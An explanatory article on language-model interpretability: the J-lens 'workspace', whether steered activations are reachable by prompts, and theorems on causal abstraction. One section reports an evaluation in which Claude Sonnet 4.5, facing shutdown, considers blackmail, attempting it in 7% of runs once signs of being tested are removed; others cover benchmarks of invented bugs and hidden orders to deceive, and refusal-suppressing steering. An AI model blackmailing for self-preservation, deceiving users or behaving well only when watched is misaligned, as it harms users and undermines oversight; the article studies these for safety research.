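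Instructions affect J-space much more than they affect the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, it represented "python" more strongly in J-space. They also tested a probe for real Python code after removing the probe's J-space component. The instruction hardly changed this probe's reading, but real Python code changed it a lot. Finding "python" with the J-lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the code as Python.

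### Tasks that bypass J-space

A model can use information without relying on its representation in J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

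A model sometimes uses information that isn't in J-space. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. But when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

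The researchers then suppressed J-space more broadly. At each token position, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. They tested this over a narrow, medium and wide band of layers. Suppression over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held the intermediate results.

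Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as deleting J-space "entirely", but the ten vectors removed are fewer than half the number typically active. The tasks the model could still do may therefore depend on J-space a little more than the results suggest.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive the removal of J-space "automatic", and admit that they can't predict which tasks these will be. If "automatic" only means that a task survives this removal, saying that J-space is unnecessary for automatic tasks is circular. The more substantive finding is that the same information, such as the language of a passage, can take different routes in different tasks.

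### Where the workspace begins and ends

On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the workspace in Sonnet 4.5 runs from about layer 38 to layer 92. Before layer 38, J-lens readings look like noise. From layer 38 on, the same words stay near the top of the J-lens's word list across neighbouring tokens. From about layer 92, the list mostly contains predictions of the next token.

All of these signs depend on the lens, which might fail in early layers. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that an early draft hadn't shown ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry into the workspace that researchers observe in brains. A later experiment addresses both points. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the weights. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From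 about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so something does change in the network at that depth. But the effect isn't unique to the workspace, because the part of the activation outside J-space also began to switch abruptly, though a little later and less sharply.

The effect of removing a concept's vector depends on where in the workspace it is removed. In one test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. After the vector for France was removed from the first third of the workspace, the model could still name the country, but it failed about five times as often when told to name a different one. Removing the vector from the last third made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model thus uses the same concept, in the same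 format, differently at different depths, so interventions at different depths may have opposite effects.

### Connections to the rest of the network

If J-space is a shared format, many components should read from it and write to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block and compared the size of its output with the output for random directions. J-lens vectors in the workspace layers produced outputs up to about ten times as large, while the output vectors of neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs about the same size as random directions did. Anthropic's summary gives a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network, but that figure is for the number of components connected to a direction, not for how much an MLP block amplifies it.

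Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers removed the 1% of workspace heads that did this best, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they removed random heads. But when they injected a concept into the prompt and asked the model what it noticed, it reported the concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%.

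Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, think the strong connections may partly reflect how the researchers chose the vectors. The J-lens picks directions because they influence the output, so those directions are bound to strongly affect the layers in between. The heads are better evidence of a common mechanism, though Butlin and colleagues note that each head may carry only fragments of J-space.

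They accept that models have a privileged set of representations, but they are not yet convinced that this set forms a single stream, in which the current contents help determine what enters next. A full workspace, as the theory defines it, would also need specialised modules that all receive the same information. The privileged set matters most for steering and monitoring, while whether it forms a stream matters more for predicting what will enter J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet explain.

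### Removing the signs of a test

The J-lens can also help test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being evaluated. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

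Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens that indicate an artificial situation and removed their J-lens vectors throughout the workspace layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds.

Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation for part of this result. Removing the vector for "test" makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may behave differently afterwards. About 52 of the unaltered runs never mentioned a test, and none of those included blackmail, whereas a rate of 7% would give about four attempts. This suggests that recognizing a test restrains the model even when it doesn't write that down, although those 52 runs may differ from the rest in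 other ways. The researchers compared the altered runs only with unaltered ones, so the effect of removing 28 unrelated vectors is also unclear.

### Training what a model would say

If silent reasoning uses representations of things a model could say, changing what the model would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training. They took 10,000 unfinished tasks from Haiku 4.5, cut each off at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the same answer, but did not train it on any of its actions in the task.

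The researchers tested the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In the first, it had to summarise a session in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and invented one. In the second, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Another model graded the responses on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the deception) to 1 (carrying it through).

The researchers also removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second:

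| Model | Invented bug | Hidden order to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, removing the vectors reversed most of the improvement. On the second, it made both models more deceptive and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of training's benefit on that benchmark must come from something else. The first result also has a weakness, because the removed vectors were less active in the original model, and removing an inactive vector changes little. A better control would remove equally active but unrelated vectors from the trained model.

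The method looks like a promising way to improve behaviour, since the training included no examples of the desired actions. The experiment is weaker evidence for the workspace account because, as Nanda points out, several other theories of how models work could have suggested it.

### An approximation that people can improve

Nanda thinks the paper's most important finding is that some kind of working memory exists, and considers the J-lens a useful but noisy way to reach it. The J-lens isn't necessarily the standard method, and probes or sparse autoencoders might reach the same contents. Noise matters more for interventions than for reading. A person can ignore a stray word in a list, but adding an inaccurate vector also adds its error to the activation, and removing one leaves part of the concept behind. Nanda therefore recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour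 rather than to confirm them.

Nanda's group reproduced several findings in Qwen with a lens computed from only 25 passages. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even with 150 passages. The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and it also does so worse than the logit lens through most of Claude's layers, so this result is only limited evidence against it. But the J-lens also lost on a test that it should have won if the theory were right. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model, and nobody has established how large a model must be to have a workspace.

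The lens has one vector per token, so it can't represent a concept that needs several tokens. On the blackmail scenario it shows "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Its output is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any indication of how the model relates them.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve the first problem with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the activations just before the model would say the word, μ_w, and compared the result with the average for other words, μ:

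t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. This is almost the same formula as the one for the most accurate probe in the example of two clouds, but that probe's direction steered badly, while the templates steer fairly well. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. This is expected under the approximation that activations follow a normal distribution and the chance of saying a word depends only on the activation. The formula then gives the average gradient of that chance, which is close to what the J-lens computes. The template lens works about equally well for short and long words, but it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

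Other improvements change how the Jacobian is computed. The R-lens treats the rescaling factor and parts of each MLP's nonlinear function as constants when it calculates gradients. According to the documentation for *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, this gives cleaner readings in early layers. If so, the original lens may have made those layers look emptier than they are.

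In October 2026 Anthropic announced the J++ lens, which builds on the R-lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

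### When reports and choices come apart

The workspace account links what a model can report to how it reasons. Kocielnik and colleagues' October 2026 study of risk-taking seems to conflict with this, since it found largely separate directions for reports and choices.

The study compared nine ways of computing a steering vector and used random directions as a control. Vectors built from descriptions of a personality, such as that of a risk-taker, affected questionnaire answers more than the control did in 31 of 40 combinations of model, method and test, but in none of 40 did they affect behaviour on the risk-taking tasks more than the control. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, while their effect on questionnaire answers stayed within the range of the control.

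Only vectors built from direct instructions about the task affected both, and the effects were weak. Even this link depended mostly on wording. After the researchers removed 12 directions that tracked wording, mainly words for quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour.

Kocielnik and colleagues then added one vector of each kind. The model's reports and choices moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the vector for self-report, the two moved in opposite directions 77% of the time, so a model can describe itself as cautious while it gambles more.

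The two results are compatible because the J-space experiments don't show that a model's description of itself reveals what drives its choices. The experiments mostly concern a concept the model is using at that moment, such as "spider", whereas a questionnaire asks about a general tendency. J-space also contains more than one direction, so a model might answer a questionnaire using "cautious" and place a bet using "more", with both words in J-space but their vectors nearly at right angles. Or its bets might bypass J-space, as its Spanish did when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French".

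Reflection training is harder to reconcile with the risk-taking study, because training a model's statements about honesty did change its behaviour. But training changes the weights across thousands of situations, while steering adds a vector to one run. The reflections also dealt with the model's specific task rather than its personality. In the risk-taking study, too, vectors based on the task influenced behaviour more than descriptions of character did.

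A direct test would split each risk vector into its J-space component and the remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did for intermediate concepts, and measure how each part affects questionnaire answers and bets. If the vectors built from a model's choices had most of their effect through the remainder, even with J-space held fixed, the J-lens would probably miss risk-taking.

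## States that prompts can reach and states that only intervention can reach

If text can't produce the states that steering produces, a successful steering experiment may reveal little about a model that the public can only prompt.

### Reachability and controllability

In control theory, an outcome is reachable from a starting point if some allowed input leads to it. A system is controllable over a set of outcomes if every outcome in the set is reachable from every starting point. A lift that only goes up can reach every floor from the ground floor, but it isn't controllable, because it can't return to a lower floor.

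In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to prompting. They used an optimiser to search for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. Across three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, the token that really came next in the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. A four-token prompt was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The percentages are lower bounds because the search may have missed prompts that work.

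*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a model as a set of nested dynamical systems. In one of these systems, the state is the model's activations, which change from layer to layer. The reachable states of that system are the ones that some prompt can produce. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens. Because that number is finite, the states these prompts reach are isolated points in a continuous space.

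### Different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different final activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

The theorem has three main assumptions. Every component must be analytic, which means a power series describes it exactly near any point. Softmax and many modern activation functions are analytic, but ReLU is not. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

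To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing a setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, for example by making an attention head copy information from the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activations. A gradient step can stretch or bend the distribution of weights but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume, so the probability is still zero after training.

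Suppose the network has a single weight θ, and the two activations are θ² and 3θ − 2. They are equal only when θ is 1 or 2, and a random θ is almost surely neither. If the activations are instead ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), both are zero for every negative θ, so a random θ can easily make them equal.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer, but notes that the guarantee does not cover training that clips gradients or uses low-precision updates. Developers of large models routinely do both, so the theorem describes an idealised model.

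Injectivity must eventually fail in finite precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ values. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation.

Nobody is likely to find two colliding prompts by sampling. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no collisions, even in models with weights compressed to 4 bits. Rounding the activations is a harsher test, and von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

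Injectivity also makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. An algorithm called SIPIT takes the activations at every position in one layer and tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Anyone who stores or shares these activations is in effect storing or sharing the user's text.

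This doesn't mean a simple classifier can read everything in the prompt. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the states of the closest two of 100,000 prompts were 0.001 apart. SIPIT can use such small differences because it reruns the model on each candidate, which a linear probe can't do.

### Every output vector has a continuous input

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025), Jiang and Haghtalab prove this for the standard transformer block, which normalises its input, applies some function f and adds the result to the original input:

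g(x) = x + f(norm(x))

The theorem holds for any continuous f, whatever the weights. Normalisation keeps its output within a fixed range, so the size of f(norm(x)) never exceeds some bound M. In one dimension, this means g(x) is always within M of x. As x increases, g(x) goes from very large negative values to very large positive ones without a jump, so it takes every value in between.

In more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. To produce a target y, one needs an x that satisfies

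x = y − f(norm(x))

The right-hand side is always within M of y, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. The fixed point of this map is the required input.

A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective, and the result extends to whole sequences of vectors. Attention layers and two-layer MLPs are not generally surjective without the normalisation and the residual connection. Jiang and Haghtalab also searched for inputs that would make GPT-2 produce each of 45 chosen word sequences. They found one for every sequence, including random words and sentences from 2025 newspaper articles that GPT-2 could not have seen in training.

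They conclude that safety training cannot, in principle, remove any output from such a network. They note that this conclusion needs a large qualification for language models, because the theorem allows arbitrary vectors as inputs, while a user can supply only the embeddings of real tokens.

Surjectivity also provably fails when the model's output vector becomes its next input. Each block adds only a limited amount to the stream, so the second output vector always lies within a fixed distance of the first. The surjectivity theorem is more relevant to robots and image generators, which take continuous inputs. Even there, the theorem doesn't limit how large the required input can be, and a camera might be unable to produce it.

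### Steered activations match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) that almost surely no prompt can produce the activations that steering creates.

The proof reuses the argument for injectivity. It replaces the distance between two natural activations with the distance between a steered activation and a natural one:

g = |natural activation for prompt s′ − (activation for prompt s + v)|²

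If v is random, g is an analytic function of the weights and v together. If v is a difference in means, v is an analytic function of the weights, and so is g. The last step is to find one setting of the weights for which g is not zero.

Someone could choose the steering vector v so that the steered activation at one token equals the activation from another prompt. But Mishra and colleagues prove that the steered run and the other prompt's run almost surely differ again at the next token.

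The result for difference in means requires that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Chat models usually wrap each prompt in a template that gives every prompt the same opening tokens, which violates the second condition, although Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet both. The conclusion probably still holds, since one suitable setting of the weights is enough, but the published proof doesn't strictly cover this case.

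### Why the theorems are compatible

It may seem contradictory that every vector has an input but steered vectors have none. The two theorems allow different inputs:

| Theorem | Allowed inputs | Conclusion | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injectivity | Prompts | Different prompts give different activations | Analytic components, random initial weights, exact arithmetic |
| Surjectivity | Any sequence of vectors | Every output vector has an input | A residual connection around a continuous function of normalised inputs |
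| Non-surjectivity of steering | Prompts | A steered activation matches no prompt | The conditions for injectivity, plus conditions on the steering vector |

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and a single block:

g(x) = x + 0.5 sin x

The three one-token prompts give activations of 0, about 1.42 and about 2.45. These are all different, so the model is injective on these prompts. It is also surjective on continuous inputs, so they can produce any activation on the line. For example, an input of about 0.68 gives an output of 1, but no token has that embedding. Steering A by adding 0.5 changes its activation to 0.5, which no token produces.

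### Near matches and rounding

Under the non-surjectivity theorem, a state is reachable only if it exactly equals one that a prompt produces. In the toy model, adding 1.42 to A's activation gives a state that is less than 0.001 away from B's but still unreachable. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would also make the state unreachable, though it would have no noticeable effect, so the theorem doesn't distinguish drastic interventions from trivial ones.

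Exact reachability therefore can't be the definition of a "natural" activation that Hewitt asked for, since it excludes almost every steering vector. A useful definition would need to measure how far a state is from the states that real text produces, perhaps as a distance from an activation manifold. Von Strauss suggests a possible yardstick, the smallest distance between the activations of two different prompts. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work.

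The proof doesn't cover rounding either. In a model with a long context window, possible prompts far outnumber the vectors that 16-bit numbers can represent, so counting alone can't rule out an exact match.

Mishra and colleagues steered three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona. They tested each vector on ten prompts. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers. A version of Llama-3.2-1B with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

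The activation at the first token depends only on that token, so a search through the vocabulary covers every possibility. The search's failure therefore shows that no prompt can reproduce the whole steered run position by position, though a longer prompt might still have a last activation close to the last steered one.

To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often behaved as if steered, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word, but its activations still didn't match. The researchers also added trained vectors, which need not correspond to any token, before the prompt. These failed to reproduce the steered answers. This doesn't contradict the surjectivity theorem, which applies when every input vector can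 change, not just the added ones.

### The same behaviour from different states

Two different states can easily produce the same behaviour. If a model always outputs its most likely token, any change too small to alter the ranking leaves the next token unchanged. Larger changes can also have little effect if they lie along directions with low capacity.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far effective steering departs from natural activations. They gave a Qwen model examples of changing verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model examples of English-to-Spanish translation. They then shuffled the answers among the examples to hide the task, and tried to restore the right behaviour by steering.

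In Qwen, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations for the shuffled and correct prompts. In Llama, they were 26 times as long. They achieved 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. Vectors scaled down to the typical length had little effect, and copying the correct activation at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of the full effect. A likely reason is that these were early layers, where the last token's activation did not yet contain the task information from the examples.

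The study covers only two combinations of model and task, both chosen because steering worked well. Still, it gives better evidence than the theorem does that steering can work in an unnatural way, because it measures the size of the departure.

Another of their experiments shows that an edited state can work like a natural one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles by writing down the current state after each move. They changed one part of that state in the activation but left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match.

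The edited activation almost certainly doesn't exactly match any activation that a prompt would produce, but the later layers used it as they would use a natural one. For interpreting a steering experiment, testing how later layers use the edited activation is more informative than testing whether some prompt produces an identical vector.

### What steering shows about prompts

Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with white-box steering does not by itself show that a model is vulnerable to prompts. They recommend that safety evaluations report steering and prompting results separately. This is sound advice because a steering attack requires access that most users don't have. But the theorem adds little support for the recommendation, because an attacker wants a behaviour and doesn't care whether a prompt produces the same internal state as steering.

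Even if no prompt can reach a steered state, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour. In the researchers' tests, a simple text-based attack worked about as often as steering on most of the seven models. On one model, which its developers had trained to withstand changes to its activations, the text attack never worked but steering did. Successful steering is therefore a reason to search for prompts with the same effect, but only that search can show whether they exist.

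An intervention can always reproduce the effect of a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that the effect of an added instruction can be written as a change to the activations at each token of the response. This change depends on the prompt and the response so far, so a fixed vector will usually only approximate it.

### Estimating which outputs are reachable

If behaviour matters more than exact states, one can measure which behaviours prompts can reach. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) do this by random sampling in *GenCtrl*. They choose a measurable property of the output, such as how formal a text is on a scale from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into bins. Starting from a given opening text, they sample inputs, run the model and record which bins the outputs fall into.

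Their method comes with a guarantee about sample size. Suppose a bin has a probability of at least p of receiving any one output. The chance that m independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and the theorem also requires m to be at least N. For 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Because the proof makes no assumptions about the network's internals, it applies to real models with rounded arithmetic, unlike the injectivity and non-surjectivity theorems.

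A bin that is empty after 104 samples may still be reachable. The guarantee covers only bins that the chosen distribution of inputs would hit at least 5% of the time, and a rare or carefully optimised prompt might reach the others. Bhargava and colleagues searched for such prompts, which is one reason their results look more favourable to control.

Controllability also requires testing different starting points. Cheng and colleagues call a bin controllable if at least a share 1 − α of starting points can reach it. They sample k starting points and keep only the bins that all of them reached. To keep the error from wrongly included bins below ε, with a failure probability of δ′ for this step, they need

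k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and both other values at 0.05, this gives 57 starting points. Using 104 samples for each would not be enough, because a 5% chance of error at every starting point gives only about 5% confidence that all 57 estimates are right. Reducing the chance of error at each starting point to 0.1% requires 180 samples for each, or 10,260 in total, and gives an overall confidence of about 90%.

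In the main language experiment, the researchers asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given formality score. Each model had up to five attempts, and after each one the researchers told it the story's score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth attempt, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target after feedback.

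Full controllability here means that at least 90% of starting points can reach every bin, not that the model does what the user asks. A model that wrote formal stories when asked for informal ones, and vice versa, could pass the test, so accuracy was measured separately. Qwen3-4B's median error was 0.09 in the five-example test. Without examples or feedback, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

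GenCtrl's results varied with the model, task and prompt, and control was often only partial. They apply only to the inputs and starting points it sampled. GenCtrl measures only outputs, so if the measured property is formality, two equally formal stories count as the same even when the activations behind them are very different. It therefore can't show whether a prompt could produce a steered activation, but its framework accepts both prompts and steering as inputs. Testing both on the same property would show whether steering produces behaviours that a given set of prompts rarely or never produces.

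## What can be proved about internal structure

Researchers who read and change activations often want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise. Researchers match parts of the network's state to the variables of a simpler algorithm, then check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

### Swapping one variable between two sums

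Suppose a small network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and we suspect that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. For 1 + 2 + 4, s is 3, and for 5 + 3 + 2, s is 8. If we replace the 3 with 8 in the first calculation, the algorithm gives 8 + 4 = 12, which is not the answer to either problem.

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input but replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared trained language networks with a small logical algorithm by making matching swaps in both. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

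The difficulty is knowing which part to copy. Suppose the network's activation is h = (s + c, s − c), and its output is the first coordinate. The two problems have the activations (7, −1) and (10, 6). Copying the first coordinate gives (10, −1) and the answer 10, which is wrong. But we can first change coordinates with an invertible function, called an alignment map:

z = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (s, c)

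The activations become (3, 4) and (8, 2). Copying the first coordinate now gives (8, 4), and reversing the map gives h = (12, 4), so the network outputs 12.

Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which learns a map by using gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activation space until swaps give the algorithm's answers. The method found perfect matches on two small tasks. One task was to decide whether one word's meaning entails another's, and there the matched part of the state consisted of separate representations of the words themselves. Researchers can therefore mislabel what a network stores even when the match is perfect.

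### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

Several algorithms can fit the same network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, go much further. They prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
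| Countable inputs | One could number all the possible inputs, as with strings of text | Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
| Injectivity | Different inputs give different states in every layer | Components that discard information, such as ReLU |
| Surjectivity onto answers | In every layer, each answer has some state that makes it the clear favourite | Output layers too narrow to favour every token |
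| Room for the algorithm | The network has neurons for all the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer | Very small networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task | Networks that make mistakes |

The toy network shows why injectivity matters. It has the same activation, (7, −1), for 1 + 2 + 4 and 2 + 1 + 4, so no map can match it to an algorithm that first computes t = b + c. If we copy in t = 5 from 5 + 3 + 2, that algorithm gives 6 for the first sum and 7 for the second, but the network must give the same output for both.

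For a network that gives different inputs different activations, the proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. The map gives each activation new coordinates, any one of which identifies the input. For example, suppose 1 + 2 + 4 becomes (17, 17) and 5 + 3 + 2 becomes (42, 42). Replacing the first coordinate of (17, 17) with 42 gives (42, 17). No input produces this combination, so the proof can choose where the inverse map sends it. It chooses an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for this swap. Surjectivity guarantees that such an activation exists, and because the inputs are countable, there are enough of them for every swap. The algorithm's answers are built into the map, so the match provides no information about how the network solves the task.

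A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, a language model is given text about Juana and Kristi and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, but the researchers could still match them to the algorithm. On models with random weights, which can't do the task, the maps scored 100%.

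These models make mistakes, which violates the assumption that their answers are correct. The mistakes remain when nothing is swapped, because the map and its inverse cancel out, but a score based on swaps may not count them.

In another task, a small network judged whether two pairs of items had the same relation (equal or unequal). With linear maps, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a clue to where the network does the computation, but the drop disappeared with nonlinear maps. Still, one algorithm for this task never scored above about 50% with any map, and in the task about names, maps trained on some names did badly on others.

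### Which maps to allow

Defenders of causal abstraction can accept all five assumptions and instead restrict which maps count. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that under a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects run almost any program. Under their own definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. They are willing to accept even unrestricted maps as a minimal kind of implementation, because these maps give control in principle. But they argue that a match explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs.

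Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup table, but it also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. This assumption is a form of the linear representation hypothesis and needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, a failed search could mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it stores its variables in a way that no linear map can isolate. Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model, but much of the research they cite looked only for linear representations.

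Better evidence comes from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the task about names around training step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, though it was sometimes higher, while the most complex nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally explain why it should favour linear maps.

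Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies the carried one in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81.

Suppose the activation is (x, y). The coordinate x is 1 if there is a carry and −1 if not, but no later layer uses it. The coordinate y is 0 for both sums, but lowering it to −2 would reduce the answer by ten. The linear map z = (x + y, x) turns the two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), into (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate of (1, 1) with that of (−1, −1) gives (−1, 1), and reversing the map gives (1, −2). The answer falls to 81, which is what the carrying algorithm would give without the carry, even though the network never uses x.

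The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It proves that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs, a different direction steers the output, and the groups of activations are tight and far enough apart. The researchers found one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Self-repair could hide some dependence on those dimensions, and the model may store a carry elsewhere. But the researchers could use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no carrying algorithm would do.

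### When no linear classifier can find a concept

Theorems about internal structure can be more informative when they state which methods of reading activations they cover. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear predictors, such as linear probes, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. "Better" here means a lower average loss, and the result holds for any convex loss function, including the one usually used to train probes.

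If all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. Since the classes share that average, the predictor's output there is the same for all of them, and always guessing that output does at least as well. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to a constant guess lowers the usual loss.

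LEACE is also a method for making the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·d] d

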